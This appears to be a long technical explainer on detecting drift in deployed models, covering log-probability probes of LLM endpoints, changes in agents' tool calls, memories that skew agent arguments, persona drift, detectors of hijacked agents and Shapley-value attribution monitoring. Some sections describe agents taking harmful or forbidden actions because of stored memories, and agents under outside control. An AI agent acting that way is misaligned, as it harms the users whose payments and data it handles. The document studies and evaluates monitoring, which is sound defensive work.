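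The rule is also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. A difference of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of 2.7, so the rule would probably miss a single step of fine-tuning. Because it compares adjacent days, it can also miss gradual changes, as any short rolling baseline can. If two versions differ by 2.0 and a provider moves a tenth of its traffic to the new one each day, the daily averages differ by only 0.2 and the alarm never goes off. If the provider switched all its traffic at once, the difference would cross the limit in about 12 hours.

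Chauvin and colleagues ran a smaller trial of their method, checking 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They looked for lasting changes, in which the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints showed such a change. Together AI, a provider, had publicly announced one of them, saying that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The method can therefore detect a real replacement, though a switch to an entirely different model is about the easiest change to detect.

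### A fault that affects only some requests

All these methods work best when a change affects every request. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes serving faults that affected only some requests, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the degraded responses went undetected for weeks.

Hourly probes from outside would have had little chance of finding the fault early. If the routing was random, a probe would have reached a faulty server about once every 125 hours at the initial rate of 0.8%. Even in the worst hour, the probe would have had only a 16% chance of reaching one. Averaging makes detection even harder. If 16% of requests had gone wrong for a whole day, the rule for live endpoints would have raised an alarm only if the faulty servers' log-probabilities differed from normal by more than about six on average. Counting individual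 responses that differ sharply from the rest would be more sensitive, just as counting large gaps between engines reveals a few bad tokens during training.

The provider can observe much more than a customer because it handles all the traffic. Suppose the fault that inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters affected one answer in 10,000. A customer who checks 100 answers a day would wait more than three months, on average, to see the first case. A provider with a million answers a day would see about 100 cases a day, and could detect the fault by counting characters from unexpected scripts.

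A model that makes an error and then corrects it gets full marks on a test that scores only the final answer, which is partly why Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. Monitoring enough tokens can therefore reveal some faults that scoring answers can't.

### Measuring drift in an agent's tool calls

Many companies now use language models as agents that act through tools, such as databases, payment systems and email. Each tool call is an action, and the agent's state includes the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and any stored memories. A change in the underlying model matters here mainly if it changes the agent's actions.

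Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on evaluating deployed systems, propose measuring the share of test requests whose outcome changes between two versions:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)).

Here x is a request from a fixed test set, and g is the system's decision, such as to answer, decline, pass the request to a person or authorise an action. Suppose the old and new versions of a customer-service agent each issue 100 refunds on the same 1,000 test requests, but only 60 requests get a refund from both. The refund rate is 10% for both versions, so a chart of it shows no change. D is 8%, because 40 requests get a refund only from the old version and another 40 only from the new one.

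Abbas and colleagues stress that a changed outcome is not necessarily a failure, since an update may correct old mistakes. D identifies which requests someone should inspect. It assumes that each version always treats a request the same way, but many agents behave randomly. If an agent issues a refund for a given request 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An engineer should therefore run the old version twice first, to measure how often the results differ without an update.

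D also misses changes within an outcome. A refund of $500 instead of $50 still counts as a refund. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, compare the calls themselves and count an action as changed if it differs in any of three respects:

- the tool, for example if the agent sends a voucher instead of a refund
- the arguments, such as the amount or the customer's account
- the execution, meaning which calls the agent makes and in what order.

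Counting how often each tool is called misses changes in the sequence of calls. Suppose the old version of a model looks up a customer's order, checks the refund policy and then pays the refund. The new version also looks up the order first, but pays before checking the policy. Both use each tool once per request, so any distance between their overall tool shares is zero. But the share of payments that follow a policy check has fallen from 100% to zero. A monitor can detect this by also counting pairs of consecutive calls.

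Arguments are harder to summarise because many are free text or numbers. DriftGuard converts each call into a standard format and then compares the fields exactly, so differences in layout or field order don't count as drift. Free text would still need a measure of similarity, since two agents can word the same search query differently.

### How memories change what an agent does

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its model and software stay the same. Many agents store memories about their users and add them to later requests. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) studied whether memories from a user's private life affect the arguments of work-related tool calls. In one scenario, the agent has a memory that the user likes to skim novels. When it later has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" data check instead of a "comprehensive"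 one.

They wrote 105 such scenarios and ran eight models on each under three conditions: without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then counted how many critical arguments changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. The share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and, depending on the model, 38% to 83% with trait memories.

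These figures show how bad the effect can get, not how common it is, because a language model wrote the scenarios and rewrote them up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Some of the memories also shared words with the tools' options, which increased the effect. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, the excess over neutral memories fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4. The effect remained in both models, so shared words can't fully explain it.

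Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened arguments from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. Software that manages memories can make this worse. It often removed the personal context when storing a preference, so a remark about one part of a user's life became a general instruction.

Several of the monitors described above would miss this kind of drift. Probing the model's endpoint would not detect it, because the model has not changed, and neither would running a fixed set of test requests with an empty memory. Counting how often each tool is called would also miss it, since the scenarios fix the tool and only the arguments shift. The study did not address whether memories also affect the choice of tool. An engineer who suspects the problem can run the same request with and without the stored memories and compare the arguments.

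Pan and colleagues' DriftGuard automates this comparison to find the memory responsible. It restores the agent's state just before an action and replays the rest of the task twice, once with all memories intact and once with the suspect text removed from one of them. Action drift means the next call differs between the replays. Outcome drift means the result improves without the suspect text, because the agent no longer takes a harmful or forbidden action or now completes a task it had failed. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers do this three times and take the majority result.

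Distinguishing action drift from outcome drift is useful because many changes in an agent's actions don't affect the outcome. For example, an agent might search a different database and find the same answer. If only the actions change, an engineer may decide to do nothing, but a changed outcome calls for a repair. Engineers can detect action drift earlier, though, because outcome drift becomes visible only after the task ends, when the agent may already have sent a payment.

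Replaying every task for every memory takes too long for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a small language model on the replay results to predict, before each action, which memories would cause either kind of drift. Its AUROC was 77% to 94% in nine tests covering three benchmarks and three agents. The best general-purpose model, given the same information and a few examples, scored 68% to 85%. On one benchmark, the predictor's AUROC fell from 94% to 86% when the history of the agent's earlier steps was removed, and to 79% when the history was shuffled. A memory can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another, so a monitor that uses only the memory has less information for predicting drift.

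These scores still imply many false alarms, because few memories are harmful. In one of the harder tests, about 4% of the memories caused drift. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, the predictor found 55% of the harmful ones, so only about one in five flagged memories was harmful.

### Scoring conversations against reference texts

Within a single long session, a programming agent may gradually stop following the user's instructions or return to behavior the user has complained about. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, calls this persona drift. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for it in the model's internal activity. Wang's detector uses only text, so it also works with models whose weights are not accessible.

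The detector compares each user prompt with two sets of short reference texts, one describing good working habits and the other known mistakes. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The prompt's score is its average similarity to the three closest good habits minus its average similarity to the three closest mistakes. If the score is low, the system adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

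Accuracy depended mainly on how Wang wrote the reference texts. The first version used general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" and had an AUROC of 51% on 100 artificial prompts, no better than chance. Rewriting the maxims as concrete statements about tasks, in the style of real prompts, was alone enough to raise the AUROC to 79%. A better embedding model added only four points, and a much slower method of comparing texts made no real difference.

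The highest reported accuracy, 92%, is not a fair estimate because Wang studied the prompts that the detector had misclassified, wrote ten new reference texts based on them, and then retested on the same 100 prompts. Wang reports 83% for separate prompts from real sessions in the paper's abstract, but writes in the evaluation section that the results for those prompts are still to come.

A more basic limitation is that the detector scores the user's prompts rather than the agent's actions. A prompt asking an agent to test its code before reporting success gets a healthy score because it resembles a good habit, even if the agent then skips the tests. A direct measure of drift would compare the agent's actions with the reference texts, or check whether it ran the tests. Adding the warnings to the instructions of six language models significantly improved one of four tested behaviours, resisting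 requests to make things up, but had no significant effect on the other three.

Systems like this also have to distinguish users' prompts from automatic notifications. Both reached the detector through the same channel, and Wang estimates that filtering out the notifications removed about 80% of false alarms.

### Changes that don't matter and changes that probes miss

A fixed prompt tests only the part of the system it passes through. A probe sent directly to the model would probably have missed the changed settings behind the Claude Code complaints, but one sent through Claude Code might have caught them. The first token can also stay the same while the rest of the answer changes. For example, a provider could save money at busy times by making the model more likely to end its answers early. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* acknowledges this gap but considers such changes rare.

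Monitoring an agent's real work avoids the problem of narrow prompts, but a change in the mix of tasks can look like drift. For example, an agent that handles more returns after the holidays will issue more refunds, even if it treats each kind of request as before.

Replaying the same requests on the old and new versions removes this effect, but replays are difficult for agents. The engineer can't issue real refunds in a test, so the tools have to return recorded or simulated results. If the new version makes a call that the old one never made, the tools have no recorded result to return.

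Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the change is for the better. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, a rival test based on MMD, which compares answers character by character, found a difference every time because a single space was missing at the start of each answer. The endpoint did differ from the published model, but hardly any customer would have cared. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

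Detectors trained to recognise bad behaviour are meant to flag only harmful changes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs of outside control. Published tests usually contain a large proportion of hijacked sessions, but such sessions are likely to be rare in practice. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that, if they were rare, most alarms from most of the detectors would be false, including those from some detectors with a high AUROC.

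New tools also caused problems for detectors. Detectors that had learned which tool names go with bad behaviour did better on familiar tools than simpler detectors that used only general features, such as the number of calls. As the share of unfamiliar tools grew, they fell behind the simpler detectors, and their alarm thresholds became unreliable. Hiding some tool names at random during training fixed much of the problem, because the detectors learned to handle names they didn't know.

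None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, partly because they had learned quirks of how the first benchmark's creators generated the data. A general-purpose language model that compared the agent's actions with the user's request did well on both benchmarks without training on either. But if hijacked sessions were rare, most of its alarms would also be false.

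## How is a shift in feature importance measured?

An engineer can rarely tell from a shift in a model's actions which inputs caused it. For models that predict from tables of data, such as the lender's, feature attributions can help narrow down which inputs caused the shift. The engineer has to choose how to calculate the attributions and how to combine thousands of them into a number that can trigger an alarm. Both choices affect which shifts the monitor can detect.

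### Dividing a prediction among the features

Most attribution monitors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. If the model has p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

S(j) = Σ [|T|! × (p − |T| − 1)!/p!] × [v(T and j) − v(T)],

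summed over every possible set T of the other features. |T| is the number of features in T, and v(T) is the expected prediction given only the values of those features. The right-hand bracket is what j adds to the prediction once the features in T are in place. The factorials weight each set by how often it comes before j when the features arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible orders.

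Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt, and its average prediction is a 0.60 probability of approval. For one applicant, the expected prediction is 0.74 given income alone, 0.52 given debt alone and 0.72 given both.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.74 − 0.60 = +0.14 | 0.72 − 0.74 = −0.02 |
| Debt first | 0.72 − 0.52 = +0.20 | 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08 |
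| Average | +0.17 | −0.05 |

The two attributions add up to 0.12, the gap between 0.72 and 0.60. This equality is called the efficiency property, and it holds for any model. In every order, the contributions are the steps from the average prediction to the actual one, so they add up to the gap. Averaging over orders preserves that total.

With 20 features, there are about a million sets to evaluate for each prediction, so libraries such as SHAP rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

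### The background data

Both the average prediction and v(T) depend on the background data, a sample of cases that the software uses to fill in missing features. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Changing the background data can therefore change the attribution even when the applicant and the model stay the same. If each extra $1,000 of income raises the probability of approval by 0.01, an applicant who earns $65,000 gets an income attribution of +0.15 against a background average of $50,000, but +0.05 against an average of $60,000.

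A monitor should therefore keep the background fixed. If every applicant's income rises by $10,000, every income attribution then rises by 0.10. If the software instead recalculates the background from each week's applicants, the average income rises too, so the attributions stay the same even though each applicant's probability of approval has risen by ten percentage points.

This mistake is easy to make, and *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) makes it in an example meant to show that attributions can reveal a uniform rise in two features. The paper's formula subtracts the old average from the old data and the new average from the new data, so the two sets of attributions are identically distributed. The example works only with a fixed background.

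### From many attributions to one number

The usual summary, the mean absolute attribution, ignores signs. If income used to add 0.10 for half the applicants and subtract 0.10 for the rest, and now adds 0.10 for everyone, its importance is 0.10 both before and after. Comparing the whole distribution of income attributions, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, would reveal the change.

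A monitor can also compare only how the features rank by importance. This gives one number for the whole model, but the ranking can stay the same even when the importances change greatly.

### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon's monitoring service compares rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score better known from evaluating search engines. Let a(f) be the importance of feature f in the training data. The service lists the features in order of their importance in live use and calculates

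DCG = Σ a(feature in position i)/log₂(i + 1).

It then divides the result by the value for the original order, so a score of 1 means the ranking hasn't changed. Nigenda and colleagues chose this score because a fall in rank counts for more if the feature was important in training. Two features of nearly equal importance can also swap places by chance with little effect on the score.

Suppose five features have importances of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 in training. The original order gives

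0.40/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.15/2 + 0.10/2.322 + 0.05/2.585 = 0.727.

If the top two swap places, the sum is 0.690, and the score is 0.690/0.727 = 0.949. The service raises an alarm below 0.9.

| Change in live use | NDCG | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every importance halves | 1 | No |
| Top two features swap | 0.949 | No |
| Top feature falls to third | 0.904 | No |
| Top feature falls to fourth | 0.876 | Yes |
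| First and third features swap | 0.828 | Yes |
| Last feature rises to first | 0.765 | Yes |
| Order reverses completely | 0.650 | Yes |

The alarm can react very slowly to a gradual decline. If the top feature's importance slides from 0.40 to 0.31 while the others stay the same, the score remains exactly 1. The score drops to 0.949 when that importance falls below 0.30 and to 0.904 when it falls below 0.15. The alarm goes off only when the importance falls below 0.10, a loss of more than three-quarters.

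The same insensitivity to size can also exaggerate a change. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from the documentation for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives an example from college admissions. The importances of SAT score, grade average and class rank are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05 in training, but 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 in live use. The order reverses, giving a score of 0.69. Live importances of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35 would give the same score, even though the three features would be nearly tied.

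The documentation still gives 0.90 as the alarm threshold, but AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, along with Clarify, the tool that calculates the attributions. Existing customers can keep using both. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends running SHAP on a schedule instead, but doesn't suggest a ranking score or an alarm threshold. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says its replacement covers attribution drift, but gives instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias. New users therefore have to choose their own measure and threshold.

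### Monitoring each feature separately

Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a service that monitors each feature's attributions individually and can compare them with the training data or with earlier live data. The guide doesn't give a formula for this comparison, and the only default threshold it states, 0.3, is for distances between distributions of input values.

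Comparing each feature's mean absolute attribution with its baseline would reveal changes that a ranking misses. If all five importances halved, this comparison would show every drop, but NDCG would stay at 1. However, each feature needs a threshold, and more comparisons mean more false alarms.

Google recommends concentrating on the most important features, because predictions are sums of attributions and a large shift in a major feature usually means the predictions have shifted too. It also suggests adding the attributions of related features. A lending model might have a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose as separate inputs, and the sum of their attributions is the contribution of the loan type as a whole. An engineer should add the signed attributions for each applicant before taking absolute values. If grade contributes +0.10 and sub-grade −0.10, together they contribute nothing, but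 adding their absolute values would give 0.20.

A feature's attributions can also shift when its values don't. If income matters more for applicants with large debts, and high earners start to borrow more, the distribution of income attributions changes even though incomes haven't.

### Training a classifier on the attributions

Monitoring features one at a time misses changes in how their attributions vary together. Mougan and colleagues propose an explanation shift detector, which compares all the attributions at once. It is a classifier two-sample test in which a second model learns to tell old cases from new ones using only their attributions. The original model did not train on the old cases. An AUROC close to 50% means the second model could not tell the old and new cases apart. If it could, an engineer can inspect it to see which features' attributions it relies on.

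The researchers mostly used logistic regression for the second model because its coefficients are easy to interpret. But logistic regression is a linear classifier, and linear classifiers are poor at detecting a change in spread. In an earlier example, applicants' debts vary twice as widely around the same average. The debt attributions then also vary twice as widely, but their average stays at zero. No straight line separates the old attributions from the new ones, so AUROC would stay near 50%. A more flexible classifier, or a KS test on the debt attributions, could detect the change.

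The choice of classifier also mattered. In one comparison, Mougan and colleagues paired six types of prediction model with seven types of detector and tested them on the same shift. AUROC ranged from 52%, barely better than chance, to 62.5%.

### What unchanged attributions guarantee

The efficiency property links this detector to the model's predictions. Rearranged, it becomes

prediction = average prediction + sum of the attributions.

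If two cases have identical attributions, and the average prediction comes from the same fixed background, their predictions are identical too. Likewise, if the joint distribution of attributions across a dataset hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of their sum, so the distribution of predictions is also unchanged. Any shift in the distribution of predictions must therefore come with a shift in the joint distribution of attributions.

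The proof requires the joint distribution of the attributions. Mougan Navarro, lead author on *Explanation Shift*, shows why in his thesis, using an example about social groups that also applies to monitoring. Suppose a model predicts x₁ − x₂, where the two features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each attribution is then +½ or −½ with equal probability. Now suppose the two features later become always equal, while each is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each attribution has the same distribution as before, so a separate chart for each feature would show no change. But the prediction is now always 0, whereas before it was 1 or −1 half the time.

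The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, because attributions can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features, the first spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the features exchange ranges, their sum still has the same distribution, a triangle that runs from 1 to 3 and peaks at 2. (The paper mistakenly calls it uniform, but this doesn't affect the argument.) With the old data as background, the first feature's attributions move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. The second feature's attributions move down by the same amount, so a monitor of the attributions can detect the exchange.

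With unlimited data, attributions reveal every shift in the distribution of predictions and some other shifts. But a test of the predictions alone can be more sensitive when data is limited, because if the whole shift is in the predictions, the classifier has to find one relevant combination of attributions among many irrelevant ones.

### Results on artificial and real data

In a first experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent features. They then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between the features without changing the distribution of either. With 50,000 cases in each dataset, KS tests on the features detected no shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

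With the original data as background, the expected product given only one feature is zero, so each feature's attribution is half the product. The average attribution is zero when the features are independent and half their correlation otherwise (0.1 in this example). The average prediction also rises by 0.2, so a test of the predictions could have detected this shift too.

In another experiment, the target did not depend on a third feature, which was later raised by one standard deviation. A test of the inputs flagged the change, but tests of the attributions and predictions did not. Monitoring attributions or predictions has an advantage over monitoring inputs here, because the change did not affect the model's behaviour.

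The table compares eight monitors in two further tests. In the first, the correlation between two artificial features gradually rises from 0 to 1. In the second, a model trained to predict income from white Americans' census data is applied to data with a growing share of people from another ethnic group. Each number is the correlation between a monitor's score and the size of the shift.

| Monitor | Artificial data | Census, boosted trees | Census, logistic regression |
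|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty of predictions | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

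The classifier on attributions and the Wasserstein distance between predictions both did well throughout. The classifier's results were equal or slightly better, but the Wasserstein distance takes much less computation. NDCG did badly, partly because it stopped rising once the new group made up 20 to 40% of the data. Once the ranking has changed, a larger shift of the same kind may not change it further.

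These correlations measure how steadily a score rises with the shift, not how soon an alarm would go off or how often it would be false. The poor result for the classifier on inputs may also reflect the classifier more than the inputs. A linear classifier can't detect a changed correlation between features whose averages stay the same, but a more flexible one could.

The detector's results also depend on the task, as they should if it measures a shift's effect on the model. Mougan and colleagues trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and tested them on several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. When the models predicted income, the attributions shifted most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth, and least in California. When they predicted whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, the attributions shifted most in Kansas.

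An earlier version of the paper, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), raises doubts about how stable these rankings are. It reported the largest shift on the commuting task in Puerto Rico, with citizenship as the main cause. The later version doesn't explain the difference.

How much attributions shift also depends on the model's complexity. When an unfamiliar group appeared, attributions barely shifted in decision trees with only one or two levels, but they did shift in more complex models. A simple tree uses few features, so changes in the others cannot affect it.

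### Why attributions shift when the model works as before

Sampling error alone can change a ranking. Suppose two features have true importances of 0.20 and 0.19, and the absolute attributions of each have a standard deviation of 0.15. In a sample of 200 cases, the less important feature will rank higher about a quarter of the time if the errors are independent. With 10,000 cases, this almost never happens. Such a swap barely changes NDCG, but an engineer reading a list of the top features might respond to it.

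Approximating the Shapley values adds further error, and taking absolute values turns that error into a bias. If a feature's true attribution is always zero, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 give it a mean absolute attribution of about 0.008. Changing the software's settings to calculate the values more precisely would lower that figure, which could look like drift. LIME, an alternative that fits a simple model to the predictions near each case, has a similar weakness. Mougan and colleagues point out that its attributions can change substantially with small changes to what counts as near.

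Correlated features cause more serious problems, because the two common ways to fill in a missing value can then give different results. The software can draw the value from the background at random, or only from background cases that resemble the applicant in the features already in place. A feature that the model ignores always gets zero credit under the random rule, but under the matching rule it can get credit for being correlated with features the model uses.

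Suppose a lending score depends only on income, but home value has a correlation ρ with income. If both features follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the matching rule gives

S(income) = income − (ρ/2) × home value
S(home value) = (ρ/2) × home value.

If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the engineer updates the background, the importance of home value falls by three-quarters, even though the model has never used home value and neither feature's own distribution has changed.

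*Explanation Shift* presents a similar linear example as a success, because testing each input separately would miss the new correlation. But each feature's attributions shift in this example only because the formula uses the old correlation for the old data and the new correlation for the new data. With a fixed background, each feature's attributions would keep the same distribution, and only their joint distribution would change.

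Retraining can have an even larger effect. Suppose annual income is the most important of the five features in the NDCG example, at 0.40, and monthly income is the least important, at 0.05. The two carry nearly the same information, so a retrained model might rely mostly on monthly income instead and make almost identical predictions with the same accuracy. If the two importances swap, NDCG falls to 0.70, which triggers the alarm.

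Adding up the attributions of the two income features for each applicant, as Google suggests for related features, would avoid this false alarm. The matching rule would also avoid it, because it divides credit equally between exact duplicates, however the model divides its weights. The matching rule shows which inputs carry the information behind the model's predictions. An engineer looking for a broken data feed instead needs the random rule, which shows which inputs the model uses, because a feed can affect predictions only through those inputs.

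After any retraining, the simplest precaution is to run the old and new models on the same cases with the same background data. If their attributions differ but their predictions agree, the new model should get its own baseline. The change still matters because a model that now relies on monthly income, for example, is vulnerable to errors in that column.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Mougan and colleagues cite several proofs that, without labels or assumptions about the kind of shift, nobody can reliably predict how much accuracy a model has lost. The basic reason is that concept drift can change the correct answers without changing the inputs, predictions or attributions. The researchers present their detector as a way to understand how a shift affects the model, and don't claim to overcome this limit. The first version of their work, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues,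 2022), was more ambitious and suggested that attributions could be a better indicator of changes in performance than existing methods.

Another limit is that, for fairly flexible kinds of model, attributions such as Shapley values can be no better than guessing at showing how a prediction would respond to a change in a feature. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, a 2022 paper by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves this, and Mougan and colleagues cite it among the known drawbacks of Shapley values.

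For example, if a model has only one feature, the efficiency property makes that feature's attribution equal to the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two lending models both have an average prediction of 0.60 and give an applicant who earns $65,000 a 0.75 probability of approval. In the first model, the probability rises steadily with income. In the second, it jumps at $40,000 and is flat above that. Income has an attribution of +0.15 in both models, but a raise would help the applicant only under the first.

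This is less of a problem for monitoring than for explanation, because monitoring only requires that attributions change when the model or its inputs change in a relevant way. If the engineer keeps the calculation and background fixed, a shift in attributions too large to be sampling error means that the model or its inputs have changed. But predictions may not have become more sensitive to the feature whose attributions grew. To check, the engineer can change that feature's value in a sample of recent cases, rerun the model and measure how much the predictions move.

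## Do shifts in feature importance predict lost accuracy?

A real shift in attributions doesn't show that a model has become less accurate. Large shifts would still be a useful warning if they usually came with lost accuracy, and more useful if they came before it.

### Three cases from practice

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes Google's best-known example, a model that recommends content to a very large number of users. In October 2019, an engineer received an alert that one feature, F1, had lost importance. Another team produced F1, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing in many cases. The engineer retrained the model, which then relied more on two other features, F4 and F6, and its accuracy recovered.

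The alarm revealed a real fault and led to a quick repair, but it is weak evidence that attributions shift before accuracy falls. Taly and Sato write only that the loss of importance was "associated with" a large drop in accuracy, and they don't say when either began. When a feature goes missing, attributions and accuracy should both change with the next batch of predictions. The engineer gains time only because attributions can be computed without labels. A count of missing values would have revealed the fault just as soon, though it wouldn't have shown how much the model depended on F1.

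*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that predicts whether patients arriving at a Southampton emergency department will be admitted to hospital. The model was trained on attendances from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its AUROC fell from 85.6% on later pre-pandemic attendances to 82.6% on attendances during the pandemic.

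The researchers calculated each feature's importance week by week. They divided each patient's absolute attributions by their sum, because a rise in the proportion of patients admitted had made attributions larger overall. For example, attributions of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.10 would become shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. The shares for breathing rate and mode of arrival rose before and during the lockdown that began on 23 March 2020. In the first weeks of March, the model's performance had not yet fallen by a statistically significant amount.

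This comes closest to an early warning, but the researchers analysed the data afterwards and set no alarm threshold. Breathing rate had also gained importance in December 2019, possibly because of flu, but the model continued to work well. A threshold low enough to give a warning in March might have given a false one in December. The raw data also showed the change in March, since fewer patients were walking in. The margin of error in a weekly AUROC could also have hidden a small early decline.

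In *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a hospital model's loss, instead of its predictions, among the input features. This is possible because Shapley values can divide up any number. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was, so a feature with a positive share of it made the prediction worse.

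One study took a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last, ran it on past records, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The overall error showed no visible change, but one room's contribution to it clearly changed. Plots of these contributions also revealed a temporary corruption of the data that nobody had noticed. Tracking the contributions can find damage too small to see in the total error, but it can't give a warning before the correct answers arrive, because the error is calculated from them.

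### Which kind of accuracy?

Whether a model has become worse can depend on the measure. In Southampton, the model's average precision rose during the pandemic even as its AUROC fell. A larger share of patients needed admission, so a prediction of admission was more likely to be right.

A simulation from Western Australia shows a larger disagreement. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its mean AUROC was 87.5%, slightly higher than the 86.0% in the training period. But its forecast of the hospital's daily bed needs was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with almost zero in the training period.

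Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding the same amount to every patient's probability leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the predicted total too high. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day, so an average error of only 3.6 percentage points in the predicted probabilities would produce an error of 7.4 beds.

An alarm based on inputs would have done little to predict AUROC, because the population stability index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25, the usual limit for a major shift, in all but one quarter. Retraining every six months reduced the error in the bed forecasts to 4.0. Williams and colleagues pooled feature importance over the six years, so their results don't show whether it shifted before the forecasts got worse. For a hospital that uses the model to plan beds, comparing feature importance with forecast error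 would be more relevant than comparing it with AUROC.

### Harm that leaves attributions unchanged

Taly and Sato give an example in which a model goes from always right to always wrong without any change in its attributions. The correct answer is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model ignores x₂ and outputs x₁, so it is always right when x₂ is 0 and always wrong when x₂ is 1.

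In the training data, x₂ is always 0 and x₁ is 1 half the time. The correct answer then always equals x₁, so the model is 100% accurate. After release, x₂ is always 1 and x₁ is still 1 half the time. The correct answer is now the opposite of x₁, and accuracy is zero. The attribution of x₁, measured from the average prediction of ½, is +½ or −½ equally often in both periods, and the attribution of x₂ is always zero.

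This could happen with an ordinary form if a new version swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" and x₂ recorded which version each customer filled in. If a model is trained only on the old version, x₂ is constant in its training data, so using x₂ doesn't help the model fit that data.

The relation between the two features and the answer doesn't change, so this is input drift, and a monitor of x₂ would detect it in the first batch. The case is also a counterexample to Duckworth and colleagues' proposed diagnostic rule that a fall in performance with stable attributions points directly to concept drift, because the cause could instead be a shift in a feature that the model ignores.

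Attributions can also shift without any loss of accuracy. In another example from Taly and Sato, every case after release has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the model is still always right. The attribution of x₁ was +½ or −½ in training and is now always +½. Comparing the full distributions would trigger a false alarm, but Google's service would not, because it compares mean absolute attributions.

### Stable rankings and rising false positives

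Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested more systematically whether attributions reveal lost accuracy. They trained tree-based models (random forests and XGBoost) on four real datasets and one artificial one. The real datasets covered household spending, credit risk, crime in communities, and reoffending by defendants (COMPAS).

They then distorted the test data without retraining the models. In some tests, they added random noise from a normal distribution. In others, they multiplied each feature by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted its average. They also took models trained on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on the real data from 2020. With two models each, this made 22 conditions.

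In each condition, they ranked features by mean absolute Shapley value and compared the most important ones before and after the change. The table gives some of the results. Its last column is for a surrogate tree, a second method described below.

| Data and model | Distortion | AUROC before and after | Top five attributions in the same position | Top five surrogate features in the same position |
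|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random forest | Normal noise | 94.7% → 84.6% | 100% | 80% |
| Spending, XGBoost | Scaling and shift | 85.4% → 79.5% | 100% | 20% |
| Crime, random forest | Scaling and shift | 90.2% → 81.1% | 20% | 0% |
| COMPAS, random forest | Scaling and shift | 70.8% → 70.7% | 60% | 60% |
| Credit, random forest | Normal noise | 75.7% → 75.7% | 100% | 60% |

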